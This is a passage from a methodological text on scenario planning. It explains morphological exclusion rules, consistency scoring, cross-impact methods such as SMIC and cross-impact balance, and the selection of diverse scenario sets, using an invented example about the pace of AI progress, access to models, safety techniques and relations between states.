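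In Johansen's matrix, none of the four types of actor is compatible with full control of the territory, so every combination that includes full control is ruled out. In Ritchey's software, if a level has no compatible partner in another factor, the group has to add one, such as "none of the above". Doing so might have prompted the Norwegian group to reconsider its judgement.

Johansen published the matrix and gave his reason for this exclusion, so a reader who disagrees can find the cell and change it. Readers usually can't do this with four scenarios that a workshop produced by intuition. Johansen also recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the group alters its judgements to see what difference they make. He acknowledges that judgement enters at every stage and that nobody can be certain the field contains every relevant future.

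### Filtering the invented example

Suppose the team adopts two exclusion rules for the invented example. The first is that fast progress cannot occur with wide access, because only a few firms could afford the computing power. The second is that wide access cannot occur with cooperation, for the enforcement reason given above. Both rules are empirical and open to dispute.

The rule against fast progress with wide access removes 4 of the 24 combinations. The rule against wide access with cooperation covers 6, but the first rule already removed 2 of those because they also have fast progress. Together, the rules remove 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 combinations and leave 16.

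| Level | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 8 | 6 |
| Steady progress | 8 | 6 |
| Fast progress | 8 | 4 |
| Few firms | 12 | 12 |
| Wide access | 12 | 4 |
| Weak safety techniques | 12 | 8 |
| Strong safety techniques | 12 | 8 |
| Rivalry | 12 | 10 |
| Cooperation | 12 | 6 |

The full set of combinations was balanced on every factor, but filtering unintentionally skewed it. A few firms now hold the strongest models in three-quarters of the remaining combinations, and rivalry outnumbers cooperation by ten to six. If the team drew five combinations at random, the chance that none would include wide access would be about 18%, compared with about 2% before filtering. A later step can correct for this by ensuring that rare levels appear in the final set, but only if someone notices the imbalance.

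The new counts measure how many settings the team can imagine for each outcome, not how likely the outcome is. Wide access appears in only a quarter of the surviving combinations, but one of those combinations could be more likely than the other fifteen put together.

The team can easily test how much each rule matters by removing it and counting the combinations that remain. Without the rule on fast progress and wide access, 18 remain. Without the rule on wide access and cooperation, 20 remain, and the four this adds all describe a world with slow or steady progress in which states cooperate while many people use the strongest models. The team should be most confident in this second rule, because it excludes a whole group of hopeful futures.

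A team shouldn't merge levels on grounds of compatibility alone. Ritchey suggests that a group can merge two neighbouring levels if it judges them identically throughout the table. In the example, slow progress and steady progress pass this test because neither appears in any exclusion rule, but a government might need quite different plans for the two.

Two-thirds of the combinations in the invented field survive, whereas in most fields, according to Ritchey, between 1% and 10% do. He adds that models of the distant future often keep many more, because it is hard to rule out long-term developments with confidence. This suggests that if a long-range AI exercise eliminates 98% of its field, the people running it were probably too confident about what they could rule out.

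### Ratings instead of yes or no

Zwicky and Rhyne worked by hand and judged each pair either possible or impossible. Groups that use computers can make finer distinctions. Ritchey normally uses three grades, with a middle one for pairs that are possible but unlikely or problematic. Other methods rate pairs with numbers, which the group uses to calculate a consistency score for each combination.

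Seeve and Vilkkumaa rate each pair from −3, for levels that strongly conflict, to 3, for levels that fit together very well. The consistency score is the mean of these ratings over all the pairs in a combination:

consistency score = [2 / (J(J − 1))] × Σ c(i, j)

Here J is the number of factors, c(i, j) is the rating for the levels chosen for factors i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, J(J − 1)/2. In the electricity example, each combination contains 15 pairs. Experts would need to supply 183 ratings, and a computer could then score all 1,728 combinations.

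The arithmetic is easier to follow with only three of the factors:

| Competition | Customer turnover | Digitalisation | Ratings of the three pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Low | Gradual | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| New entrants from other industries | Low | Gradual | −3, −3, 3 | −1 |

The new entrants would probably win customers and speed up digitalisation, so their pairings with low turnover and gradual digitalisation each get a rating of −3. Low turnover and gradual digitalisation fit each other well, so that pair gets a 3. The three ratings add up to −3, an average of −1 per pair.

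On this scale, good pairs can offset bad ones. If one of the fifteen pairs in a combination of all six factors strongly conflicts at −3 and the other fourteen each score 1, the mean is 11/15, or 0.73. That combination ranks above one in which ten pairs score 1 and five score 0, for a mean of 0.67. This ranking is wrong if the conflict is a logical contradiction, because the first combination is then impossible no matter how well its other pairs match.

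A group can rule out impossible combinations by including minus infinity in the rating scale. Seeve and Vilkkumaa give the example −∞, −1, 0, 1, 1.5. A single rating of minus infinity makes a combination's mean rating minus infinity, whatever its other ratings are, while higher ratings can still offset milder conflicts. Some authors multiply the ratings instead of adding them, in which case a rating of zero rules out the combination.

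Seeve and Vilkkumaa use the scale from −3 to 3. They object that hard exclusion can discard interesting combinations because of one perceived inconsistency, and they cite Johansen's paper as an example. The invented example supports their objection. Suppose the team rates fast progress with wide access at −3, and considers the combination in which safety techniques are also weak and states are rivals. If each of the other five pairs scores 1, the mean is (5 − 3)/6, or about 0.33. The combination remains a candidate because its score is positive, although a hard rule would have removed it. A planner who worries about the misuse of powerful AI would probably want to keep it.

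The type of inconsistency is a reasonable guide to which scale to use. Minus infinity suits logical contradictions, and perhaps physical impossibilities, while finite ratings suit empirical doubts. Normative objections shouldn't affect the score of an exploratory scenario. Most groups would then have very few hard exclusions, and therefore far more combinations to choose from than Johansen had.

Graded ratings also have weaknesses. Taking the mean lets three ratings of 1 exactly offset one rating of −3, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that ratio. Ritchey calls this sort of problem "false resolution", meaning measurement finer than anyone's knowledge allows. The group also has to decide how many combinations to keep. Seeve and Vilkkumaa suggest the best 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the size of the field, but a cut-off by rank keeps the same number however well the combinations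 fit together.

High scores may also favour familiar combinations. In the electricity example, the top score goes to traditional competition with low turnover and gradual digitalisation, which sounds much like business as usual. Experts can safely give a 3 to levels that already exist together, since these are known to be compatible, but they may cautiously give an unfamiliar pair a 0. Seeve and Vilkkumaa recognise this risk and suggest encouraging experts to explore unusual relationships so that surprising combinations may also score well, though it is hard to know how well this works.

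### Contradictions among three factors

A combination can be impossible even if every pair of outcomes in it is possible. Suppose the team believes that cooperating states would slow AI progress if safety techniques were weak. Fast progress, weak techniques and cooperation then cannot all occur together, but any two of them can. Rival states might race ahead with weak techniques. Cooperating states might allow fast progress if the techniques were strong, or slow it if they were weak.

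Only one of the 16 surviving combinations has fast progress, weak techniques and cooperation together, and excluding any pair of these levels would remove other combinations too. Excluding fast progress with weak techniques would remove the race ending of *AI 2027*. Excluding fast progress with cooperation would remove the future in which cooperating states develop AI quickly and safely, perhaps the most attractive in the field. Excluding weak techniques with cooperation would remove two worlds in which states hold AI back because they know it isn't safe. Consistency scores don't solve the problem either, since they average ratings of pairs.

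The team can write a rule that names all three levels, but first it has to notice that the three cannot occur together. Checking every triple takes a lot of work, since the ten-factor field has 7,680 triples compared with 720 pairs, and it would still miss contradictions among four or more factors.

Rhyne's answer was to filter twice. *Futures Map* says that participants first check the pairs and then ask whether each remaining combination is coherent as a whole. In the remark Duczynski quotes, Rhyne said the second filter removes about half of the combinations that pass the first. This is a practitioner's estimate, but if it is roughly right, passing the pair check is weak evidence that a future makes sense. A group that stops after the pair check could easily choose an incoherent combination for its final set.

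Reading every surviving combination is feasible only when few remain. A team could read the 16 in the invented example in a few minutes and Duczynski's 403 in a day or two, but not the tens of thousands that a cautious group might keep from a large field. Duczynski instead merged combinations that differed by one level in at most three of the seven factors. This cut the 403 to 46 but did not remove combinations that fail as a whole, and he admits that it risked diluting the exercise.

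### Rules that expire

An exclusion that is right today can become wrong within ten years. Ritchey writes that earthquakes cannot "yet" be prevented, and he lets groups flag pairs that new technology might make possible. The Norwegian judgement about Russia depended on the size of Russia's forces and on how quickly Norway and its allies could respond, both of which can change within the life of a defence plan.

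Exclusions in AI scenarios are especially vulnerable to becoming outdated, because the facts behind them can change during the period the scenarios describe. The invented rule against combining fast progress with wide access, for example, depends on the price of computing power. If a cheaper way to train models appeared in the third year of a ten-year scenario, the rule would fail for the remaining seven. A single scenario could also pass through two combinations if access started narrow and widened later.

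Rhyne's tree allows for such a story because its branches lead from one combination to another. Duczynski's group built its tree by moving sticky notes around a wall until everyone agreed that the transitions were plausible. But the group had already filtered the combinations with a single table of exclusions for the whole period, so the tree could not include a combination that becomes possible only later.

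A team could instead make a separate table for each period. Even with the small invented field, two periods give 24 × 24 = 576 sequences, and the team would also have to judge which changes from one period to the next are possible. It takes less work to note beside each exclusion the fact it depends on, such as the price of computing power, so that someone can reconsider the exclusion when that fact changes.

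## Tracing how each factor pushes the others

Compatible levels can still push each other to change. In the invented example, the exclusion rules left 16 combinations, including one with fast progress, few firms, strong safety techniques and cooperation between states. No two of those levels rule each other out. But if fast progress tempts each state to try to get ahead, and cooperating states tend to slow AI down, then fast progress and cooperation weaken each other. The world could pass through this combination but probably wouldn't stay there.

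Teams using cross-impact methods look for such problems by judging how strongly each level of one factor promotes or hinders each level of another. They have to judge both directions, because rivalry may speed up progress more than progress increases rivalry. This doubles the number of judgements, from 30 to 60 in the invented example and from 720 to 1,440 in the ten-factor field.

The main argument for this extra work is that people can't do it in their heads. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) writes that ten factors have 90 possible links, about half of which usually matter. He doubts that anyone can weigh 45 influences at once, and cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 finding that people can reliably handle about seven items. This makes it unlikely that a group has traced every effect through discussion alone, particularly the indirect ones.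 It doesn't directly show that people write bad scenarios, because Miller's evidence came from tasks such as telling stimuli apart and repeating lists.

### A card game and a matrix of probabilities

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the first cross-impact method in 1966. Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* that they turned it into a game called Future, and that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies for its 100th anniversary. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. At the end, the stack of events that had happened formed a scenario.

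Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed a computer version in 1968. In the form Gordon later described, experts give each event an initial probability and then estimate, for every pair, what the probability of one event would become if the other occurred. The computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it occurs, and adjusts the odds of all the others. Suppose event A has a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3), and event B would raise that to 60% (odds of 3 to 2). Whenever B occurs, the program multiplies A's odds by 4.5. After many runs, each event's new probability is the share of runs in which it occurred.

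A team can then change a number and run the program again. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, experts give a 20% chance that returns on conventional research will decline. When he treats it as certain that chemists will do much of their research by computer, that chance falls to 13%. He recommends spending more effort on the judgements that make a large difference when changed. Ten events need 90 conditional probabilities and 40 events need 1,560, and he warns that people are likely to lose concentration before they finish.

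### When the probabilities contradict one another

An expert's conditional probabilities have to fit the initial ones. Gordon imagines 100 futures, with event A occurring in 50 of them and event B in 60. The two must occur together in at least 10 futures and can do so in at most 50. The probability of A given B therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. In general:

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

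The lower limit is zero if the left side is negative, and the upper limit is one if the right side exceeds one. An expert who says that B would make A impossible has contradicted their initial estimates and has to change one of them. Gordon considers what people learn from this one of the main benefits of the exercise.

Two conditional probabilities can each respect these limits and still contradict each other. The chance that both events occur must come out the same whichever event the calculation starts from:

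P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Gordon's own chemical example breaks this rule. In it, computer-based research has a 25% chance of happening, and if it happens, the chance of declining returns drops from 20% to 5%, so both events occur in 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of futures. But if returns decline, the chance of computer-based research doubles to 50%, so both events occur in 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of futures, eight times as many.

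Both answers make sense as claims about causes, since declining returns could drive companies to use computers, and computers could improve the returns. But a conditional probability also reflects whether one event is evidence of another. If companies mostly turn to computers because returns have fallen, then widespread computer-based research is a sign that returns did fall. Most experts will probably think the question is about causes, but the formula requires an estimate of how often the two things occur together.

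Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements a set of probabilities must meet and expressed misgivings about how people were using the method. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, still think any expert would find it hard to give fully consistent estimates.

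### How SMIC repairs them

In *Prospective des systèmes*, Duperrin and Godet introduced SMIC 74, a French method that mathematically corrects contradictions in experts' probability estimates. Experts estimate the probability of each event overall, then its probability if each other event does or doesn't occur. SMIC assigns a probability to every possible combination of events occurring or not occurring. With six events, there are 2^6 = 64 combinations. Their probabilities add up to one, and the probability of any event or pair of events is the sum over the combinations that include it, so the results cannot contradict each other. SMIC looks for a set of probabilities that fits the experts' original answers as closely as possible.

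Gordon's two events illustrate the repair in simplified form. Suppose their initial chances stay fixed at 25% and 20%. The experts' answers imply that both events occur in either 1.25% or 10% of futures, and the value with the smallest squared error is halfway between, about 5.6%.

| | Experts' answers | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both events occur | 1.25% or 10% | 5.6% |
| Declining returns, given computer-based research | 5% | 22.5% |
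| Computer-based research, given declining returns | 50% | 28% |

The probabilities now agree, but the experts' opinions have largely disappeared. They thought computers would make declining returns much less likely, but the repaired figure is slightly above the initial 20%. A full SMIC run would spread the correction over more numbers, but it would still lose the direction of the influences, because state probabilities record only which events occur together.

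*Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000* (Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux, 1975), a study of nuclear energy up to 2000, used SMIC to choose scenarios as well as to correct probabilities. A working group with about twenty engineers from France's electricity company and its atomic energy commission listed 65 variables. After narrowing these down and consulting experts, the group ranked the possible states by probability and chose a trend scenario and several contrasting ones from them. Ranking by probability is a natural way to find the trend scenario, but it biases the set towards what the experts already expect unless the group deliberately looks further down the list for contrasts.

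Roponen and Salo take a more recent approach to the same problem. They ask how many times more likely one event becomes when another occurs. This ratio should be the same in both directions, so the estimates in the chemical example, which give 0.25 one way and 2 the other, contradict each other. The method solves a series of optimisation problems to find probabilities for all scenarios, even when some estimates are inconsistent. Roponen and Salo applied it to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces.

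The method of calculation can affect the results as much as the judgements do. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) compared random simulation with a method based on difference equations and found that the ranking of events by impact may depend on which one the analyst uses.

### Cross-impact balance

Weimer-Jehle created cross-impact balance (CIB) in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets. A team using CIB rates each influence on a scale that usually runs from −3 (strongly hindering) to +3 (strongly promoting). These ratings aren't probabilities and don't have to obey the laws of probability, so declining returns can promote computer-based research even though that research hinders declining returns.

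The ratings go into a cross-impact matrix. In the invented example, suppose the team agrees on the following numbers, which appear in the same order as the levels in each heading:

| If this level holds | Pace (slow, steady, fast) | Access (few firms, wide) | Safety (weak, strong) | Relations (rivalry, cooperation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | – | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Steady progress | – | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
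| Fast progress | – | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 |
| Few firms | 0, 0, 0 | – | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Wide access | 0, 0, 0 | – | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Weak safety techniques | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | – | 0, 0 |
| Strong safety techniques | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | – | 0, 0 |
| Rivalry | −2, 0, +2 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | – |
| Cooperation | +1, +1, −2 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | – |

The team needs a reason for each number. For example, it might think that slow progress lets other developers catch up, which widens access, and that cooperating states would limit who may hold the strongest models. Each group of numbers adds up to zero, because whatever promotes one level of a factor must hinder another. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends this but doesn't require it.

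To test a combination, the team calculates an impact score for every level of every factor. The impact score is the sum of the influences that the level receives from the chosen levels of all the other factors:

impact score of level l of factor j = Σ C(chosen level of i → level l of j), summed over every other factor i

A combination is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen level scores at least as high as each of its rivals. Ties therefore pass.

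The hopeful combination of fast progress, few firms, strong safety techniques and cooperation fails this test on both fast progress and cooperation. Cooperation gives fast progress a score of −2 and each of the two slower levels +1. Fast progress gives rivalry +2 and cooperation −2, and the few firms add nothing to either. Access passes because few firms score +4. Safety passes on a tie, because fast progress pushes towards weak techniques as strongly as the few firms and cooperation together push towards strong ones. The failing scores show where the levels conflict, which an exclusion rule would not reveal.

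Only three of the 24 combinations are consistent. The table shows the margin by which each chosen level beats its closest rival.

| Consistent combination | Pace | Access | Safety | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, few firms, weak, rivalry | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow, few firms, strong, cooperation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Steady, few firms, strong, cooperation | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

None of the remaining scenarios has wide access, although the team never said it was unlikely, let alone impossible. In this matrix only slow progress promotes wide access. But progress stays slow only with cooperation, which pushes towards few firms twice as strongly as slow progress pushes towards wide access. Each rating seems reasonable alone, and a group could easily approve them all without realising that together they rule out a level. Two of the four scenarios in the earlier two-axis grid, both with wide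 access, also fail.

The calculation can also reveal indirect connections. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 3^5 = 243 combinations, of which two are consistent. In both, two of the people, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion even though neither directly influences the other.

In the earlier three-factor example, cooperation slows progress only when safety techniques are weak. The matrix above cannot represent this condition because CIB adds up influences. Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states, including one with conditional influences, though it may need extra factors or levels. His 2023 book also shows how to use a separate matrix for each context, which here means one for weak techniques and one for strong. Both solutions work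 only if the team notices that the influence is conditional.

### Following a combination until it settles

The team can also start from an inconsistent combination and trace how the influences change it. Weimer-Jehle calls this succession. Under the usual rule, the team switches every inconsistent factor to its highest-scoring level at the same time, recalculates the scores, and repeats. Because the number of combinations is finite, the process must end either at a fixed point, which is a consistent combination, or in a cycle.

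Suppose progress is steady, safety techniques are strong and states cooperate, but access is wide. In the first step, cooperation pushes access back to a few firms, while wide access pushes the states into rivalry. In the second, rivalry speeds up progress, and in the third, fast progress weakens safety techniques. These steps turn a fairly comfortable world into one with fast progress, access limited to a few firms, weak safety techniques and rivalry between states.

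The result depends on changing both factors at once. Weimer-Jehle describes another rule, for cases where some factors react faster than others, that changes only the first inconsistent factor in a fixed order. If that order follows the columns of the matrix, access returns to a few firms before the states react. Nothing then pushes the states into rivalry, so they keep cooperating.

A fixed point's weight is the number of starting combinations that end at it. Weimer-Jehle shows that every succession rule has the same fixed points, but the weights can differ between rules. They are quite different even for this small matrix, partly because slow progress and steady progress tie under cooperation, so fast progress could change to either.

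| Rule | Ends at fast and rivalry | Ends at slow and cooperation | Ends at steady and cooperation | Ends in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors at once, ties go to slow | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All factors at once, ties go to steady | 18 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One factor at a time, ties go to slow | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

In the cycle, the world alternates between two states. One has slow progress, few firms, weak techniques and rivalry, and the other has the opposite of all four. The cycle is a poor basis for a scenario because it disappears under either of the other rules. This means it results more from the timing of the calculation than from anything about AI. A cycle that persisted under several rules would deserve more attention, since it might describe a real pattern of reaction and counter-reaction.

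### Changing the judgements

A sensitivity test of the ratings takes seconds with software, and the invented example is small enough to test by hand.

| Change to the matrix | Consistent combinations | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Cooperation gives access +1, −1 | 4 | Slow, wide, strong, cooperation joins |
| Cooperation gives access 0, 0 | 3 | Slow, wide, strong, cooperation replaces its few-firms version |
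| Cooperation gives pace +1, 0, −1 | 2 | Steady progress disappears |
| Rivalry gives pace −1, 0, +1 | 3 | Nothing |
| Rivalry gives pace 0, 0, 0 | 7 | Four more worlds with rivalry join, two of them with wide access |

If cooperation promotes few firms a little less strongly, wide access returns, and the combination of slow progress, wide access and cooperation joins the set. The effects of slow progress and cooperation on access now cancel out, as do the effects of slow progress and wide access on relations. Slow progress was already tied with steady progress, so the combination passes on three ties and its place in the set is fragile. The earlier exclusion rule had removed this combination by declaring wide access and cooperation incompatible. The same worry about enforcing agreements can produce either an absolute ban or a moderate push that other factors can outweigh, depending on which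 question the facilitator asks.

Halving the effect of rivalry on pace doesn't change the results, because relations are the only influence on pace and the order of pace's levels stays the same. Weimer-Jehle proves more generally that multiplying all the influences on one factor by the same positive number never changes the results, and neither does adding the same number to every rating in a group. A team therefore only needs to agree on the relative sizes of the influences on each factor, though even this is often difficult.

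The steady combination survives partly because the team entered only zeros for the effects of steady progress, which leaves rivalry and cooperation tied. The tie is informative if the team meant that steady progress favours neither. But if the team entered zeros because nobody knew what to write, the scenario survived partly because of a gap in their knowledge. A note giving the reason for each zero would help readers tell the difference.

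When experts disagree, analysts can add their matrices together or calculate the results of each separately. Weimer-Jehle's book covers both methods. Separate results seem better for choosing scenarios, because a sum can hide that two experts see quite different stable worlds, and both might belong in the set.

CIB also doesn't guarantee a useful number of scenarios. Weimer-Jehle expects most users to want perhaps three to six clearly different ones, but one matrix in his book has a single solution and others have too many. If too few combinations are consistent, or none of them includes an important level, a team can accept slightly inconsistent ones. In the invented example, letting each chosen level score up to two points below its best rival raises the number of scenarios from three to eight, three of which have wide access. The size of this tolerance is a judgement that also affects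 which scenarios the team gets.

### Four million worlds in 2040

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has used CIB on a much larger scale. Its *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the world in 2040 using 11 factors, including the economy, world order, conflict, climate, food and information technology. The factors have 45 levels in total, which can be combined in 4.05 million ways. After 18 months of preliminary work, the team entered more than 1,800 judgements. Only 11 combinations were consistent, or about one in 370,000.

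Homer-Dixon and colleagues group these into three futures. Nine of the 11 are versions of "Illiberal Decline", which has poverty, inequality and violence. "Mad Max" is a general collapse. "Hope" has strong democracy, low violence, a breakthrough in green technology and a managed rollout of information technology. Succession led about three million starting combinations to Illiberal Decline, about 540,000 to Mad Max and only about 11,000 to Hope. That leaves about 460,000 combinations, which presumably end in cycles.

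The nine versions of Illiberal Decline fall into four groups, and versions in the same group differ in only one factor, such as whether warming by 2100 exceeds 4°C. All nine have a consistency value of zero, which means that in each of them at least one chosen level only ties with a rival. A one-point change in the right place could therefore remove any of them. The cluster as a whole is probably more robust, because breaking a tie between two near-identical scenarios often leaves one of them in place. In Hope, the chosen level for every factor beats its rivals by at least two points, and in Mad Max by at least one. By this measure Hope is the hardest scenario to remove, even though it attracts the fewest starting points.

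Ten of the 45 levels, including a war between great powers, warming below 2.5°C and the strongest form of global governance, appear in none of the 11 scenarios. The team considered each level distinct enough to define, yet a government that prepared only for the consistent scenarios would not prepare for a great-power war. The invented example had the same problem when it lost wide access, but the stakes here are much higher.

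Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures, which is more than the method can show. They reason that the world is likely to end up in a stable arrangement because such arrangements persist. But a stable arrangement can be very hard to reach from the present. The weights don't solve this problem, because they count every starting combination equally, however far it is from the present. Splitting one level into two similar ones could also change the weights. Roponen and Salo object that CIB and similar methods provide no probabilities, which keeps them out of formal risk analysis. The weights don't supply those missing probabilities.

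Another doubt concerns what the ratings mean. In Weimer-Jehle's account, a larger number means a stronger influence, but Homer-Dixon and colleagues use it to mean greater confidence that the influence exists. Adding these confidence ratings lets three tentative guesses balance one well-established effect, even if that effect is far stronger. Homer-Dixon and colleagues also enter a zero when an influence is too uncertain to judge, so some of the ties may reflect missing knowledge.

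Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the ratings to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. This is plausible for large sums, but less so for a result that depends on ties, where a small leftover error can determine whether a scenario survives. The researchers also acknowledge that the team members' values inevitably influence their judgements, which could push the errors in one direction. They plan to publish the matrix with a justification for every rating, so that others can enter their own numbers and compare the results.

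### Transitions and shocks

Stable worlds may not be the ones that matter most to a planner. A government preparing for the next ten years of AI has to deal with whatever happens before things settle, and they may never settle. In the invented example, the combination of fast progress, strong safety techniques and cooperation is unstable, but if it lasted three years, states could negotiate their most important agreements in that time. The consistency rule removes this combination regardless of how long it would last. Weimer-Jehle's book lists an assumption of stable trends among the method's limitations.

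A level can describe a development over the whole period, such as "access narrows until 2030 and then widens", instead of an end state. The consistent scenarios are then combinations of developments that support each other. Succession also gives some idea of the route to a stable combination. Both help with transitions, but the team has to think of the relevant developments when it defines its levels, and the route can depend a lot on which factor reacts first, as the example of steady progress with wide access shows.

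To study a shock, a team can fix one factor at a chosen level and see which levels of the other factors are consistent with it. Weimer-Jehle's book covers deliberate interventions and surprises, including a global economic crisis that he adds to the matrix of an imaginary country called Somewhereland. In the invented example, the shock could be an irreversible leak of the strongest models. With access held wide, two combinations of the other three factors are consistent. One has fast progress, weak techniques and rivalry, and the other has slow progress, strong techniques and cooperation. These are the two wide-access scenarios from the two-axis grid. The ordinary test rejected them, but they can last while something outside the matrix keeps access wide.

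This reply works well for shocks that someone has thought of, and it gives a team a principled way to restore a level that the test removed. It works less well for surprises that nobody has imagined, though no other method of choosing scenarios handles those well either. Timing remains unresolved because a step in succession has no fixed length. The three steps from wide access to a race between states could take three months or ten years, so the team would have to estimate the duration separately before writing the story.

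## Choosing scenarios that cover the factors evenly

A team that has filtered its combinations may still have dozens left. Picking the ones with the best scores may not give a varied set, because high scorers tend to resemble one another. In Seeve and Vilkkumaa's three-factor electricity example, the six most consistent combinations are 111, 433, 121, 211, 333 and 432, where the digits give the levels of competition, customer turnover and digitalisation. Both 121 and 211 differ from 111 on only one factor, as do 333 and 432 from 433. The six combinations therefore describe essentially two futures, a calm market and an upheaval led by newcomers, with three similar versions of each.

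A set of scenarios can be faulty even when each scenario in it is fine, so inspecting them one at a time won't reveal the problem. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, describe two such faults. In a conservative set, every scenario stays close to business as usual. An unbalanced set arbitrarily mixes some conservative scenarios with some extreme ones. To avoid both faults, they recommend choosing the set that is mathematically as diverse as possible. They found that an existing set of storylines was not maximally diverse, and they urge climate researchers to aim for more diversity. This finding is only a mild criticism of the storylines, since almost any set that people choose by other means will fall short of a mathematical maximum.

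### Four targets for a set

To choose the set as a whole, a team needs a target that a computer can check. The table gives four such targets, where n is the number of scenarios in the set, n(a) is the number that contain level a, and n(a, b) is the number that contain both a and b.

| Target | What the set must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance | The distances d(s, t) between scenarios are as large as possible, in total or for the closest two |
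| Level coverage | n(a) ≥ 1 for every level a |
| Factor balance | n(a) = n / v for every level a of a factor with v levels |
| Pairwise coverage | n(a, b) ≥ 1 for every permitted pair a, b |

The simplest measure of distance between two scenarios is the number of factors on which they differ. Tietje's *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (2005) presents three ways to find a small set once experts have rated the consistency of the factor levels, including one based on a distance indicator. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, look for the most diverse small set in a morphological field. They designed their measure to work even when people disagree about how to define the factors and levels, or about what counts as diverse. CGIAR, an international partnership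 for agricultural research, used their software to develop regional scenarios about food security and environmental change.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that a set can score well on distance and still leave out levels that the participants thought plausible. The invented example confirms this. Suppose the team wants four scenarios and tries to keep the closest two as far apart as possible. The best it can do is a distance of two factors, and this set achieves it:

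- slow progress, wide access, weak safety techniques, rivalry
- slow progress, few firms, strong safety techniques, rivalry
- slow progress, few firms, weak safety techniques, cooperation
- fast progress, few firms, strong safety techniques, cooperation

This set omits steady progress. Other sets with the same minimum distance include it, but a program that scores sets only by minimum distance rates them no higher.

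The team could instead maximise the total distance between scenarios. Each factor adds to the total the number of pairs of scenarios that differ on it. This number is [n² − Σ n(a)²] / 2, where n is the number of scenarios in the set and n(a) is the number with level a of the factor. It is largest when every level is equally common, so maximising total distance favours factor balance and has the same problems.

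A more refined distance gives extra weight to rare levels. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use one to draw a map of the candidate combinations:

d(s, t) = √[ (1/J) × Σ (z(s, a) − z(t, a))² / p(a) ]

The sum runs over all levels, J is the number of factors, z(s, a) is 1 if combination s contains level a and 0 otherwise, and p(a) is the share of candidates that contain a. In the invented example, only 4 of the 16 remaining combinations have wide access, so a difference in access adds 1/0.25 + 1/0.75, or about 5.3, to the sum. A difference in safety techniques adds 4, because half the combinations have each level. The larger contribution from access partly corrects the imbalance that the exclusion rules created.

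Some practitioners group similar scenarios. *Robustness Analysis*, a 2018 guide from the consultancy denamics, tells users to discard every combination with a totally inconsistent pair, have a computer cluster the rest by similarity, and pick three to five that differ clearly. But it also tells them to have experts rate the plausibility of each level from 0 to 1, multiply the ratings within each combination, and favour combinations with high products. If one level of a factor is rated 0.2 and another 0.8, a combination with the first scores a quarter as much as the same combination with the second. The scoring therefore favours scenarios the experts expect, which reduces the spread gained from clustering.

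*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, by Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, aims to reduce the number of judgements by treating all the factors, even those that nobody can measure, as if they followed a joint bell curve. It then chooses scenarios along the directions in which the curve spreads most. Ten factors with four levels each have 720 pairs of levels but only 45 correlations. However, a correlation can express only a tendency in one direction, so it cannot represent a belief that both slow and fast progress favour rivalry while steady progress doesn't.

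Factor balance comes from experimental design. A researcher comparing fertilisers tests each one on the same number of plots and balances soils and watering schedules across them, so that no fertiliser benefits from better conditions. Pairwise coverage comes from software testing. Testers cannot run a program under every combination of settings, so they choose a set of runs that includes every pair of settings at least once. This catches faults caused by two settings together, but it can miss faults that need three. Pairwise coverage helps planners less than testers, because someone has to judge whether a plan fails in a scenario, whereas a program crash is easy to recognise.

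These targets require very different numbers of scenarios. With ten factors of four levels each, four scenarios can show every level, but even 16 cannot show every pair of levels from different factors. Nine yes-or-no factors, as in CFG's field, need only six scenarios for pairwise coverage if no pair is ruled out. A team that wants to see how its factors combine should probably reduce the number of levels per factor before it drops any factors.

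### Covering every level, step by step

In 1997 Jenkins treated choosing scenarios as a set cover problem, which means finding the fewest combinations that together contain every level. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that many sets may tie for smallest, and that some may contain rather inconsistent combinations. In the invented example, 42 different sets of three cover all nine levels. Seeve and Vilkkumaa therefore add weights so that a computer chooses, among the smallest sets, the one whose weakest members are most consistent.

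The team first ranks all its combinations by consistency score and keeps the best ones as candidates. In the three-factor electricity example, it keeps six. The team then records which levels each candidate contains.

| Candidate | Consistency score | Level that no other candidate contains |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | none |
| 433 | 2.67 | none |
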